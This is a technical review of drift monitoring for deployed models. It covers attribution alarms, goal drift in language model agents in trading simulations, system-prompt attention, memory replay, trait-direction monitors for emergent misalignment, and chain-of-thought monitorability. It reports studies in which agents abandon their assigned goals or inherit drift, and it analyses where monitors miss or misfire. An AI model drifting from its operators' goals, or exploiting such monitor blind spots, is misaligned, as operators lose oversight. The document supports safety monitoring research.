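Operators can set an alert limit for each feature, and a lender should choose its own. Google Cloud's *Monitor feature attribution skew and drift* gives a default of 0.3, which it describes as a distance between input distributions. If the same limit applied to the attributions of a predicted probability, a feature's average contribution would have to change by 30 percentage points to trigger an email alert.

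Google still offers attribution monitoring, but its future is uncertain. Google Cloud's *Introduction to Model Monitoring* lists it as part of version 2, which is in preview. Google fully supports version 1 but is not developing it further. Google's instructions for attribution monitoring also require Vertex Explainable AI, a separate service that Google deprecated in March 2026 and will shut down on 16 March 2027. Customers who depend on that service will need another source of attributions.

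### False alarms and lead times in live use

None of these hospital or vendor accounts includes a false-alarm rate or a lead time for attribution alarms in live use. Companies may keep such figures private or may have published them somewhere obscure.

Nigenda and colleagues had the best opportunity to provide them, since they wrote after more than two years of customer use. But they tested only the bias alarms, running the procedure 100 times at each sample size, including in a setting where any alarm would be false. With about 2,000 cases, it was almost always right. Some of their lessons from customers are about convenience. For example, one in six interviewees preferred a graphical interface.

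Without these figures, success stories are almost no guide to how well a monitor works. Suppose a company runs 200 models and four start to fail each month. If its monitor catches three of those and raises false alarms on one in ten healthy models, it produces about 20 false alarms a month. The company could still publish three true success stories every month.

Healthy models are missing from the comparison. To measure false alarms, a company also has to check what happened to these models, including those that never raised an alarm. Repairs complicate the comparison because once an engineer retrains a model, nobody can observe how the old one would have performed. The company can get around this by running the old model in the background without acting on its predictions.

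A lender could test whether attribution monitoring gives early warning of lost accuracy with little extra work, because it eventually learns the outcomes for each month's customers anyway. It would need to log every attribution alarm and every month without one, along with the alarms from a simple chart of the inputs. After nine months, it could date any loss of accuracy, calculate how far in advance each alarm came, and check whether the attributions had revealed anything that the chart missed.

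## Attribution to instructions and goal drift in language model agents

A credit model gets the same ten features for every applicant, so a monitor can chart each of them for years. A language model agent instead gets a transcript that grows with every step and contains its instructions, the user's messages, its own past actions and the results of any tools it has used. An operator has to decide which parts of the transcript to treat as features before charting anything.

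### What counts as a feature in a transcript

The smallest candidate unit is a token, a word or part of a word. Most attribution methods can score single tokens, but the 300th token may belong to an email in one transcript and a stock price in the next, so tracking its score across transcripts would be meaningless. Node labels caused the same problem in the experiments on transaction graphs.

*Tokengeist* (Tang, Barke and Agarwal, 2026) scores whole sentences, because punctuation and common words can attract misleading spikes of attention. It then gives each turn (one message from a user, an agent or a tool) the score of its highest-scoring sentence. A longer turn is more likely to contain a high score by chance, so a monitor should compare turns of similar length.

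For goal drift, the most useful feature is the instruction that sets the goal. It appears in every transcript with the same wording, so its attributions can form a series. Some agents store notes from earlier tasks and retrieve a few of them at each step. Each retrieved note can also be a feature.

The operator also has to choose which output to explain. A natural choice is the log-probability of the action the agent took, which is a single number even if the action is a long command.

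### Goal drift in a trading simulation

Researchers need a separate measure of goal drift to tell whether a fall in attribution to the instruction reflects goal drift. Arike and colleagues obtained one from a simulation in which an agent manages a fund's portfolio. The system prompt, the text that a developer places before the conversation, gives the agent a goal such as minimizing the carbon emissions of the companies it invests in. Each step is one trading quarter, with new prices and a new budget. Some stocks suit the assigned goal, and the rest suit a competing goal, such as maximizing profit.

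The main score compares $\phi$, the share of the available budget that the agent puts into stocks that suit its goal, with and without pressure to abandon the goal:

$$GD_{\text{actions}} = \max(0,\; \phi_{\text{baseline}} - \phi_{\text{test}})$$

If the share is 80% without pressure and 60% with it, the score is 0.2. A second score measures drift through inaction as the extra share of the portfolio still in the wrong stocks at the end. Scores can't fall below zero, so random variation alone makes their average positive. For example, if the two shares differ only by chance and the difference has a standard deviation of 0.1, the average score is 0.04.

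They tested four models from 2024 (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini) with 20 random seeds. To pressure the agents, they used news articles and emails that favoured the competing goal but contained no order to switch. When the system prompt simply stated the goal, drift scores were between 0.25 and 0.37 for agents told to cut emissions and between 0.51 and 0.93 for agents told to make a profit. Telling the agent to pursue only its stated goal significantly reduced drift for every model.

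In a harder test, the agent had to maximize profit temporarily and then return to cutting emissions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had an action score of zero in all 240 runs, even after 64 quarters and over 90,000 tokens of profit-seeking, while GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 quarters. Agents generally drifted more by failing to sell their old stocks than by buying the wrong new ones. An attribution monitor has no output to explain when the agent doesn't place an order, so it would have to track the probability of a "sell" order even then.

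Arike and colleagues also tested what causes the drift. They replaced the profit-seeking phase with one message of equal length that repeated a single token. Drift was much lower than after real trading in almost every case, so distance from the instruction explains little of it. They then replaced the agent's past replies with random strings, and drift rose with the number of such replies. They take this as suggestive evidence that agents copy patterns from their transcripts. The evidence is weak because most of the correlations were not statistically significant. Also, an agent that copies gibberish can't place orders, so it would get the maximum drift score without having adopted another goal.

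### Drift inherited from another agent's transcript

Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the simulation with newer models and ten seeds. They scored each quarter by the amounts invested in stocks that suit the goal and in the others:

$$GD_t = 0.5 - 0.5\,\frac{B_{\text{goal}} - B_{\text{other}}}{B_{\text{total}}}$$

The score is 0 if all the money is in the right stocks and 1 if it is all in the wrong ones. It returns to 0 when an agent fully corrects itself, which makes it better for testing alarms. With the earlier, cumulative score, an agent that bought the wrong stocks for the first 10 of 30 equal quarters and then corrected itself would still end at 0.33.

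Under the original pressure, the newer models hardly drifted in 30 quarters. Menon and colleagues then gave them the transcript of a run in which GPT-4o-mini had already drifted, and let them continue it for ten quarters. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash generally drifted further. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently kept to the assigned goal. When the inherited transcript included a temporary goal that lasted 32 quarters, only GPT-5.1 consistently returned to zero drift. Most of the others spent new money correctly but didn't sell what they already held. Every continuation in the pressure test started from the same GPT-4o-mini run, so the results may depend on that transcript.

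Another of their experiments shows that an instruction can lose its influence before any drift occurs. Each model pursued profit for 15 quarters, and then the researchers edited the system prompt to make emissions the goal. Qwen3-235B and the standard Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept maximizing profit. Both had followed the prompt until the edit, but the test suggests that the prompt's wording no longer determined their purchases. An attribution monitor might have raised an alarm while measured goal drift was zero. By a strict definition that would be a false alarm, but an operator who planned to change the agent's instructions would want to know.

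### The system prompt's share of attention

The share of attention that goes to the system prompt is the series that takes the least compute to record. Each attention head in a language model assigns weights to all the tokens so far, and the weights sum to 1. The system prompt's share is the sum of the weights on its tokens.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) supported this idea in *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*. They had two chatbots talk to each other for eight rounds, each with its own system prompt, such as an instruction to reply only in French. To measure a chatbot's drift, they replaced its partner's message in each round with a test question and scored the reply automatically. In a set of 200 conversations, LLaMA2-chat-70B gradually stopped following its own prompt over the eight rounds and even began to follow its partner's.

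Li and colleagues then recorded attention in one head of LLaMA2-7B during 12 conversations. The share of attention on the system prompt stayed roughly level during each reply and dropped sharply between replies. But this model was smaller than the one in which they measured drift, and they say they observed only that the drop in attention and the drift occurred together.

Some decline is unavoidable. As Xiang (2026), in *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers*, explains, a fixed prompt gets a smaller share as the text grows. If a head spreads its attention evenly, a prompt of $P$ tokens has this share after $t$ further tokens:

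$$s(t) = \frac{P}{P+t}$$

A 500-token prompt receives half of the attention after 500 further tokens and 5% after 9,500. If an operator sets up a Shewhart chart from short conversations, in which the prompt's share averages 50% with a standard deviation of 5 points, the lower limit is 35%. The share falls below that limit after about 930 further tokens, so every long conversation sets off the alarm, whether or not the agent has drifted.

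The trading experiments suggest that this is a serious problem. Under uniform attention, a long filler message reduces the instruction's share as much as a trading history of the same length, so a chart of the share would look the same in both cases, even though the filler caused much less drift. Real attention may treat repeated filler differently, but outsiders can't read the attention weights of the closed models that Arike and colleagues used.

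### Comparing conversations of equal length

The remedy is to compare each conversation with normal ones of the same length. The operator collects conversations in which the agent followed its instructions, and calculates the mean $\mu(t)$ and standard deviation $\sigma(t)$ of the share at each length. The chart then follows

$$z_t = \frac{s_t - \mu(t)}{\sigma(t)}$$

If the share in normal conversations averages 5% after 9,500 tokens, with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point, a share of 5% gives $z = 0$ and a share of 2% gives $z = -3$.

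Dividing by $P/(P+t)$ would be simpler but less accurate. Xiang found that attention to the prompt in the first layer of Qwen2.5-0.5B followed this kind of decline on average over 2,048 tokens, but swung about 30% above and below it as the text grew. A baseline of matched conversations would include such swings. The conversations should also have a similar number of turns, because Li and colleagues observed drops between replies, and involve similar tasks, because long conversations are often the difficult ones.

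The published run lengths for a CUSUM don't hold within a conversation, so counting whole conversations is safer. The operator can record the lowest $z$ in each normal conversation and choose a limit that, say, 2% of those conversations would cross.

### Why attention is a poor measure of influence

Xiang measured the prompt's influence more directly by running a model on two different prompts followed by the same human-written text, so that any difference in the model's internal activations had to come from the prompts. In the trained models, which had at most 1.5 billion parameters, the difference beyond the first layers shrank roughly in proportion to $t^{-\alpha}$, where $t$ is the length of the shared text and $\alpha$ was between about 0.55 and 0.7. Each doubling of the text therefore reduced the difference by about a third. The difference shrank at the same rate whether the prompts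 were two unrelated sentences or two sentences that differed by one word.

Xiang also proves that, for a broad class of models, the difference eventually shrinks to zero when the text is the same. However, the bound is uninformative for trained models at the lengths used in the experiments.

Attention weights were a misleading measure of this influence, partly because of attention sinks. These are tokens, often the first one, that receive a lot of attention but pass on little information. In the trained Pythia-160m model, the first token received 5–10% of the attention in the later layers. In a chatbot, the first token usually comes before or within the system prompt. If the operator counts it as part of the prompt, a sink of this size could equal or exceed the 5% that uniform attention would give a 500-token prompt followed by 9,500 other tokens.

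Attention to the prompt also misses the prompt's indirect influence, because later tokens take in information from it and pass it on. In the deeper layers of Pythia-160m, about half of the late difference between prompts came through these later tokens, although the direct and indirect parts partly cancelled and the split is approximate.

The prompt also affects later output indirectly, through the text the model has already written. When models wrote freely for 512 tokens, a simple classifier could still identify the prompt's language from the recent text with 81–84% accuracy. But when the same text followed both prompts, the trace of the prompt's language in the activations faded about as fast as the trace of a single changed word. Similarly, an agent told to cut emissions might keep buying clean stocks mainly because its transcript is full of clean purchases. The instruction caused those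 purchases, so low direct attribution to it would not be a sign of drift.

When Xiang artificially increased attention to the prompt in Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, the share of answers entirely in French, as the system prompt required, rose from 31% to 94%. In eight-turn conversations with a larger model, the share that stayed in French throughout rose from 78% to between 84% and 91%, but with 32 conversations per condition, the increase could be due to chance. These experiments show that attention can affect whether a model follows an instruction, but not that ordinary variations in attention predict when it will stop.

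### Changing the context and replaying

A more direct measure of influence is to change part of the transcript and see what happens to the action. The simplest version removes part $j$ from the transcript $C$ and recalculates the log-probability of the action $a$ that the agent took:

$$I_j = \log p(a \mid C) - \log p(a \mid C_{-j})$$

This takes only one extra run of the model per part, because the action is already known. But, like the deletion-based score in the graph experiment, it can miss an instruction's influence when the rest of the transcript already makes the same action likely. Suppose the probability of buying a clean stock is 95% with both the emissions instruction and a record of past clean purchases, 90% with only the instruction, 93% with only the record, and 30% with neither. Removing the instruction lowers the probability by only 2 points. The instruction's Shapley value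 is 31 points, the average of its effect without the record (60 points, from 30% to 90%) and with it (2 points, from 93% to 95%). A monitor based on removal could therefore raise an alarm only because a well-behaved agent has built up a long record of good behaviour.

Replacing the instruction with its opposite, as Menon and colleagues did, is more informative. If the probability of a clean purchase falls from 95% to 10%, the instruction still controls the agent. If it falls only to 90%, the agent is following its own past behaviour instead. An operator could run this check on a copy of the transcript every few steps without disturbing the agent.

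Rescoring one action does not show its later consequences. To see those, the operator has to let the agent continue from the altered transcript, which takes much more compute. In *DriftGuard*, Pan, Chen and colleagues (2026) use such replays to find which retrieved memory is misleading an agent. They rewrite one memory at a time, removing the suspect content but keeping the harmless facts, and run the rest of the task with and without the change. They record whether the next action changed and whether the outcome improved, for example from failure to success.

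Their agents retrieve four memories per step, and the researchers repeat each comparison three times. Each step therefore needs 15 continuations, three with the original memories and 12 with one memory altered. If every continuation runs to the end, the continuations for a 30-step task total about 7,000 agent steps.

### A learned substitute for replay

Pan and colleagues therefore run the replays only in advance, to produce training data. They fine-tune a 7-billion-parameter model to predict the replay results from what is known before each action. When the agent is running, this model scores each memory in one pass, and any memory that scores above a threshold is rewritten before the agent acts.

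On the hardest of three benchmarks, with GPT-5.6 Luna as the agent, about 4% of memories were harmful. At a setting that flagged 10% of the harmless memories, the detector found 55% of the harmful ones. Out of 1,000 memories, it would correctly flag about 23 and wrongly flag about 96, so four in five flags would be wrong. It still ranked memories better than Claude Opus 5 did when given examples. On the other two benchmarks, it found 67% and 73% of the harmful memories at the same setting.

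Removing the history of the agent's actions made the substitute's predictions clearly worse on all three benchmarks, and shuffling it made them worse still. A memory's effect evidently depends on when the agent retrieves it, so checking stored memories once in advance would not be enough.

An operator could train a similar model to predict the influence of an instruction. But its predictions could become wrong as the agent or its tasks change, and the operator might mistake these errors for goal drift. Replaying a small random sample of steps each week would help the operator tell the two apart.

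### Tracing through earlier turns

Replay measures how much a part of the transcript affects the action, but not through which steps. Tang and colleagues trace those steps for statements in a conversation. In one example, an airline's agent tells a customer, "your travel insurance will provide a full refund". Ordinary attribution gives the highest score to the message just before this statement, which confirms a cancellation but does not mention insurance. *Tokengeist* finds the earlier turn in which the agent worked out that the customer was eligible, then applies attribution to that turn, eventually reaching the customer's stated health reason and the booking record.

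At each stage the method keeps the three highest-scoring earlier turns and continues until it reaches a message from the user or the system prompt. When it reaches a tool's result, it goes to the agent's request for that tool and traces the request's source. On 3,970 statements from 685 conversations, ordinary attribution found 11–38% of the original sources and *Tokengeist* found 82–94%. Much of the gain comes from following the conversation step by step. Doing so raised the share of sources found by a scorer that compared only the meaning of the text, without reading the model's internals, from 40% to 77% on the larger dataset.

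Tracing could solve part of the problem of indirect influence. If a purchase follows from an earlier plan, and the plan follows from the emissions instruction, tracing could link the purchase to the instruction even when the instruction's direct attribution is close to zero. A monitor could then chart the share of actions that can be traced back to the goal.

However, Tang and colleagues mainly selected specific facts such as dates, amounts and identification numbers. A goal slightly influences many choices instead of supplying a fact for one, so it might never rank among the top three turns. Language models also wrote the reference answers, and people checked a sample, so the answers show where the information appears but not what the agent used.

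The method can also trace a closed model's transcript by having an open model read it. That works for finding the source of a refund claim, but it measures the open model's attention, not the closed model's. If the closed agent starts to neglect its goal, the open model's attention to the instruction may not change.

### Attribution graphs with one set of concepts per turn

*Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (Der, Kamath and Thompson, 2026) traces influence inside the model. A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, describes a model's activations as a short list of active concepts, such as "stock investment advice". Most SAEs produce a list for every token, but Der and colleagues first average the activations over each turn, so each turn gets one list per layer. They use gradients to build an attribution graph, which estimates how much each concept affects concepts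 in later layers and turns. For a 250-token conversation with ten turns, the graph has about 5,000 nodes instead of 128,000.

One study tested whether attribution graphs could identify the relevant instruction in a system prompt of 12 paragraphs. Each of eight requests related to one paragraph. For example, a multiplication problem related to a rule about showing the working. In all eight cases, the relevant paragraph's share of the system prompt's attribution was higher than with a neutral request, by 0.3 to 1.8 percentage points. If rises and falls were equally likely, the probability of eight rises would be 1 in 256. The method therefore seems to detect something real, but the changes are small. The mathematics paragraph's share, for example, rose only from 6.2% to 7.0%. The study used just one neutral request for comparison, so the normal variation is unknown and an operator couldn't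 set alarm limits from these results.

Measuring each paragraph's share of the system prompt's total attribution removes the trend caused by conversation length if longer conversations weaken every paragraph's attribution by the same proportion. But the shares also wouldn't reveal that an agent was gradually ignoring the whole prompt.

Der and colleagues checked the graphs by nudging concepts in one turn and measuring the effect on others, in 300 conversations of two, four or six turns. The graphs' estimates agreed substantially with the measured effects, but the agreement weakened as conversations got longer. An agent that trades for 30 quarters produces a much longer transcript than any of these conversations, so its graphs would need a new check.

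### How to test an attribution series against goal drift

The two trading studies used the agents' investments to score drift, while the studies of tracing, replay and attribution graphs checked their methods against other standards. A direct test would record both attributions and goal drift at every step of the same runs. The trading simulation suits this test because it measures drift without relying on the agent's account of its goals. The agent would have to be an open-weight model so that researchers could compute attention, gradients and the probability of each action.

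The test would include these types of run:

| Type of run | What the agent experiences | Correct result |
|---|---|---|
| Gradual pressure | News and emails favour the other goal | An alarm before the investments change, if they change |
| Filler | An equally long transcript with no pressure | No alarm |
| Faithful takeover | Another agent's transcript that follows the goal | No alarm |
| Drifted takeover | Another agent's transcript that has left the goal | An alarm at once if the new agent continues the drift |
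| Temporary goal | An instruction to pursue the other goal for a while | No alarm unless the agent fails to return |

Researchers should set the alarm limits using separate runs without drift, and decide in advance what counts as harm, such as a drift score above 0.2 in two consecutive quarters. They can then calculate the lead time for each run. They also need many harmless runs to estimate the false-alarm rate. If a monitor raises no alarm in 20 of them, the true rate could still be as high as 14%. With no alarms in 100, the upper limit falls to 3%.

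Evaluations should also compare the attribution series with signals that are easier to obtain. One is transcript length, since a series that merely tracks length is useless. Another is the agent's answer when asked what its goal is. Arike and colleagues asked this at the end of their runs, and the answers agreed closely with the drift scores. But Menon and colleagues found that several newer models identified the right goal and still failed to pursue it, so attributions might catch cases that the question misses.

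The hardest part may be finding an agent that drifts gradually. The newer models barely drifted under steady pressure, and having a model take over a transcript that has already drifted leaves no time for an early warning. Arike and colleagues advise against using their simulation to compare future models and recommend longer, more complex tasks. An older open-weight model that drifts under pressure could be used for a first test, but a newer model might drift for different reasons and without the same warning.

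## Whether internal signals move before behaviour in language models

Much of the evidence on timing in language models comes from studies that don't measure attributions. Two of them track activations, the numbers that a model's layers compute as it reads text, and another tracks the quality of the model's answers. These studies are still relevant because attribution monitoring also depends on something measurable changing before behaviour gets worse. But activations describe the model's internal state rather than its use of the input, so one could move early and the other late.

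### Trait directions

A trait direction is a direction in a model's activations that corresponds to more of some trait. In *Trait-Space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) extracted directions for seven traits: honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, corrigibility (willingness to accept correction), sycophancy and confidence.

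For each trait, they wrote five system prompts that call for the trait and five that call for its opposite. They combined each prompt with the same 30 questions and recorded the activations at one middle layer, just before the model would begin its reply. That gives 150 activation vectors with the trait and 150 without it. The trait direction is the difference between the two averages, scaled to length 1:

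$$d = \frac{\bar{h}^{+} - \bar{h}^{-}}{\lVert \bar{h}^{+} - \bar{h}^{-} \rVert}$$

To measure a later version of the model, they ran a probe set of 115 neutral prompts through it and averaged the activations. They then projected the change since the start of training onto the trait direction:

$$\Delta s^{(k)} = \bigl(\bar{h}^{(k)} - \bar{h}^{(0)}\bigr) \cdot d$$

Here $\bar{h}^{(0)}$ is the original model's average and $\bar{h}^{(k)}$ is the average at checkpoint $k$, a copy of the model saved during training.

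Suppose a layer has only two activations, which average (4, 3) on the harmless prompts and (1, −1) on the harmful ones. Dividing the difference, (3, 4), by its length, 5, gives the harmlessness direction, (0.6, 0.8). If fine-tuning moves the average on the probe set from (2, 2) to (1, 1.5), the harmlessness reading changes by $0.6 \times (-1) + 0.8 \times (-0.5) = -1$. The same arithmetic applies to real layers in these models, which have about 4,000 activations.

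### An alarm at the same time as the harm

Nghiem and colleagues used these readings to detect emergent misalignment, in which training on narrow harmful data makes a model behave badly on unrelated topics. They fine-tuned four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters and saved a checkpoint every ten training steps. Each checkpoint answered 72 open-ended questions, and GPT-4o judged the answers. They counted a checkpoint as dangerous if more than 6% of the usable answers were misaligned. For each model, they trained a random forest on four datasets to estimate this percentage from the seven readings.

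They then tested the monitor on 468 checkpoints from three other datasets. It missed 4 of the 217 dangerous checkpoints (1.8%) and wrongly flagged 5 of the 251 safe ones (2.0%). A monitor that used only the total distance the activations had moved missed 24% of the dangerous checkpoints, and one that used the training loss missed 47%.

These error rates are a poor measure of how early the monitor detects harm. Runs that became dangerous had, on average, about nine of their 13 checkpoints over the threshold, so the monitor could score well even if it detected harm long after it began. Among the 24 dangerous runs, the first alarm came before the threshold was crossed in 4 runs, at the same checkpoint in 16, and afterward in 4, so the median lead was zero.

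The design makes a lead of zero likely. The random forest learned to estimate the current share of misaligned answers, so a perfect estimate would cross 6% at the same time as the actual share. Training the forest to predict the share 20 steps later would be a better test of early warning.

The step at which the harm began is also uncertain. With 72 usable answers, it takes five misaligned ones to cross the 6% threshold. A model with a true rate of 4% would cross it by chance about one time in six, so the recorded start could easily be a checkpoint or two off. Leads of less than ten steps also can't be detected, because the researchers saved no checkpoints closer together than that.

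None of the false flags came from the 12 runs that stayed safe throughout. But all 12 used the same dataset of number sequences, which barely changed the activations. Even if these runs were a fair sample of harmless training, finding no false flags in 12 runs would be compatible with a true false-flag rate of up to 22%.

### Harmless training also moves the readings

In a harder test, Nghiem and colleagues used a dataset about extreme sports to train each model once on reckless answers and once on safety-conscious answers to the same prompts. Training on the safe answers moved the readings 72% as far as training on the reckless ones in LLaMA, and 65% as far in Qwen. Yet at most 0.5% of answers were misaligned after the safe training, compared with 7–26% after the reckless training.

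An alarm based on distance alone would therefore be poor at telling the two apart. The monitor with all seven readings did much better, wrongly flagging 2 of 216 safe checkpoints and missing 6 of 96 dangerous ones. However, four of those misses were in Qwen, which had only eight dangerous checkpoints.

Longer training causes more false alarms. In 626 steps on Alpaca, a harmless set of general instructions, all four models stayed below the 6% threshold, but an alarm based on how far each model had moved along the main direction of drift flagged about 69% of the checkpoints. Adding the number of training steps to the monitor, and a long harmless run to its calibration data, removed the false flags in three models and reduced them to 2.8% in the fourth. The monitor still caught every dangerous checkpoint in an equally long run on risky financial advice. Before setting alarm limits, an operator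 therefore needs harmless runs about as long as the one being monitored, or normal conversations of similar length when monitoring conversations.

### A reasoning model whose answers stayed the same

In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) compared trait readings with answers from the same models and measured the noise in both. The main model was Qwen3.5-9B, which can reason in writing before it answers. One set of 30 questions, each in six wordings, tested for self-interest. An answer counted as aligned if the model declined money, access or influence that its task didn't require. Another language model classified the answers.

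Kaplan began with a null test, asking every question twice for each of 40 combinations of model and settings. The two rounds typically differed by about 3 percentage points, and the 95% interval for the difference excluded zero in 2 of the 40 cases, as expected by chance. With reasoning on, a drift of about 3 points could be detected with the self-interest questions 80% of the time. With reasoning off, Qwen's answers varied more, and the smallest detectable drift was about 6.5 to 8 points.

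Kaplan then fine-tuned the model on 6,000 answers to medical questions, replacing a growing share of the correct answers with subtly harmful ones. The table compares each version with one trained only on correct answers. The first two columns of results show the change in the share of aligned answers to the self-interest questions, in percentage points. The last column shows the shift in the power-seeking reading as a percentage of the shift when all the answers were harmful.

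| Harmful share of training data | Answers, reasoning on | Answers, reasoning off | Internal reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 | −4.7 | 20% |
| 50% | −0.9 | −15.0 | 49% |
| 75% | −1.2 | −30.4 | 71% |
| 90% | −8.7 | −36.1 | 94% |
| 100% | −12.1 | −42.9 | 100% |

With reasoning on, the Qwen models' answers showed no detectable drift until 90% of the training answers were harmful, although the internal reading had been rising since 25%. With reasoning off, their answers got steadily worse as the harmful share increased. The difference also appeared on new medical questions, where the model trained on 75% harmful answers gave harmful advice 2% of the time with reasoning on and 42% with it off. Llama 3.1 8B, which has no separate reasoning phase, behaved like Qwen with reasoning off.

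At 75% harmful, just 256 tokens of reasoning reduced the drift in the answers from 21 points to 5. In a separate run, 256 tokens of repeated dots reduced it from 23 points to 15, though that effect may be due to chance.

In the model trained on 75% harmful data, only 6 of 349 replies combined misaligned reasoning with an aligned answer, so the reasoning doesn't seem to have been a cover for bad intentions. Kaplan suggests that the training examples, which contained no reasoning, mainly changed how the model answers when it doesn't reason first. Reasoning may also give the model's original safety training another chance to take effect.

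A ceiling could explain part of the effect, because reasoning pushes every version close to 100% aligned, but it can't explain most of it. With reasoning off, alignment fell from about 88% to 57% at 75% harmful. The same change in the odds would take a model that starts at 97% down to about 84%, but the measured rate with reasoning on stayed at 95%.

### Early warning or a change that reasoning keeps out of the answers

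The internal reading moved at much lower doses of harmful data than the answers did, but this doesn't show that it would move earlier in time. Each row of the table is a separate model, and none of them went on from 75% harmful data to 90%. If a company retrained its model every month on data that slowly got worse, the reading might well rise months before the answers changed. But if it trained the model once on 75% harmful data and always left reasoning on, the answers might never change, and the alarm would be false by the usual definition.

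The comparison with reasoning on is also uneven, because Kaplan took the internal readings with reasoning off, before the model had written anything. The model's answers had also drifted in that setting. A reading taken after the reasoning, just before the answer, might have shown much less movement.

With reasoning off, the readings shifted little or no earlier than the answers. At harmful shares of 25%, 50% and 75%, the readings had made 20%, 49% and 71% of their full shift, compared with 11%, 35% and 71% for the answers. The readings' leads of 9 and 14 points at the two lower shares were smaller than the 16-point difference between two training runs with different random seeds.

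The reading therefore detected a change that had already happened but didn't show in the answers because of the reasoning. Similarly, the graph models with a second route could lose one way of reaching the right answer and still have another. An operator would want to know about such a change, because companies often shorten or switch off reasoning to save money, and the harm would then appear at once. But the operator could learn much the same thing by asking the questions with reasoning off, which doesn't require access to the activations.

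The readings alone also can't show that a change is harmful. Training Qwen on correct medical advice shifted its power-seeking reading without making the model more self-interested, and this shift was about twice as large as the additional shift from harmful answers. A monitor that compared each new version with the original model would probably have flagged the harmless one. Kaplan could separate the two effects only by training a matched version on correct answers.

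Monitoring the model's written reasoning is another option, but it may become less useful. The UK AI Security Institute reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that monitoring relies on are weakening. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) finds that better text prediction in the base model and some architecture changes make a model better at reasoning without writing its reasoning down.

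### Conversations of 100 turns

Fine-tuning changes a model's parameters, but an agent can also go wrong while its parameters stay the same. Şenol (2026), in *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning*, tested this in 100-turn conversations. In each turn, the user reported events, such as a delivery to a warehouse, and asked a question with an exact answer, such as how many crates the warehouse now held. GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3 70B and Gemma 3 12B each had 30 conversations. These models are weaker than current ones. Şenol excluded a stronger model, Gemma 4 31B, because it did too well on even the hardest questions.

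Accuracy fell from about 60% in the first five turns to about 10% after turn 20, even when the questions stayed easy. When the models received a correct summary of the current state instead of the conversation history, accuracy after turn 20 was 65–71%.

Şenol then checked three signals that don't require the correct answer. Consistency measures how often repeated answers to the same question agree, stability measures how similar their wording is, and coherence measures whether successive reasoning steps avoid contradicting each other. While GPT-4o-mini's accuracy dropped from 0.61 to 0.08, its stability rose from 0.94 to 0.98 and its coherence slipped by just 0.07, to 0.47. Consistency eventually declined too, from 0.79 to 0.64, but by then the model had already lost most of its accuracy. Between turns 6 and 15, consistency rose while accuracy halved.

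This makes sense if the model gets the number of crates wrong early and then builds on its mistake. Its later answers can agree with each other and follow logically from the wrong number. Şenol didn't measure attributions, but attribution to the model's own earlier replies might be a better signal here, because it could show the model relying on its old answer instead of the user's reports.

A control chart doesn't work for the early collapse, because accuracy starts falling at turn 1 and leaves no reference window. Şenol therefore also tested detectors on the conversations with correct summaries. The questions changed in difficulty partway through 18 of the 30 conversations for each model.

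The detection rules came from GPT-4o-mini's conversations and transferred badly to the other two models. A CUSUM on accuracy detected the change in difficulty within 33 turns in 6 of 18 conversations with Llama and 1 of 18 with Gemma. This rule needs the correct answers, which a deployed system wouldn't have. A rule based on coherence doesn't need them, and it raised alarms in 11 of the 18 conversations with Llama and 16 of the 18 with Gemma. But when the difficulty stayed the same, it also raised alarms in 6 of 12 conversations with Llama and 3 of 12 with Gemma.

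The coherence rule was therefore little better than guessing for Llama. Coherence did contain some information for Gemma, because the gap between 16 of 18 and 3 of 12 is too large to be chance. But a false alarm in a quarter of normal conversations is far too many for a company that handles thousands of them.

The CUSUM failed partly because of its settings. It averaged 20 turns and ignored the first 20 averages, so it couldn't raise an alarm before turn 40, although some changes came at turn 34. A later version with turns 1–30 as the reference window detected 14 and 15 of the 18 changes from accuracy, but only 5 and 8 from coherence. In the nine conversations where both raised an alarm, the coherence alarm came first only once.

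### How much one conversation can reveal

A single conversation contains too few answers to reveal a moderate drop in accuracy. Şenol derives the smallest drop $\delta$ that a monitor can detect from the average of $W$ turns, pooled over $m$ conversations:

$$\delta \ge \frac{z_{1-\alpha}\,\sigma_0 + z_{\beta}\,\sigma_1}{\sqrt{mW}}$$

Here $\sigma_0$ and $\sigma_1$ are the standard deviations of a right-or-wrong answer before and after the drop. The terms $z_{1-\alpha}$ and $z_\beta$ are standard normal quantiles for a false-alarm rate of $\alpha$ and a detection rate of $\beta$. The table gives the result for 80% accuracy before the drop, 20-turn averages, a 5% false-alarm rate and an 80% detection rate:

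| Conversations pooled | Checked once | Checked every turn from 34 to 100 | Simulation of the actual detectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.24 | 0.38 | about 0.5 |
| 6 | 0.10 | 0.15 | about 0.2 |
| 18 | 0.05 | 0.09 | about 0.1 |

The changes in question difficulty lowered accuracy by only 0.1 to 0.3, so the detectors had little chance of finding them in one conversation. Pooling conversations works for a company running many similar ones, provided they go wrong at about the same turn, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know whether one agent has drifted during a long task.

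The formula applies to right-or-wrong answers, which are a very noisy measure. A trait reading can take any value and may vary much less from turn to turn, so a single conversation might be enough. In *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration* (2026), Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn built a chat interface that displays such readings at every turn for Llama-3.1-8B. The interface reads the activations at the end of the user's message, so the display changes before the reply begins. In a trial with 246 people, the display helped participants predict and judge the chatbot's behaviour. A warning just before a reply could stop a bad answer, but this doesn't show that the readings move several turns before the behaviour does.

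### What each signal requires

| Signal | Access | Calibration | Labels | Cost of a check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trait readings | Activations | Harmful and harmless fine-tunes | Judged answers, for calibration only | 115 prompts, with no replies to generate |
| Test questions | Any model that answers questions | A null test and a matched harmless fine-tune | A judge for every answer | Hundreds of answers, more with reasoning |
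| Consistency and stability | Repeated answers, and reasoning text for stability | Normal conversations without a decline | None | Two extra answers per turn in the 100-turn study |
| Coherence | Reasoning text | Normal conversations without a decline | None | A second model to check for contradictions |
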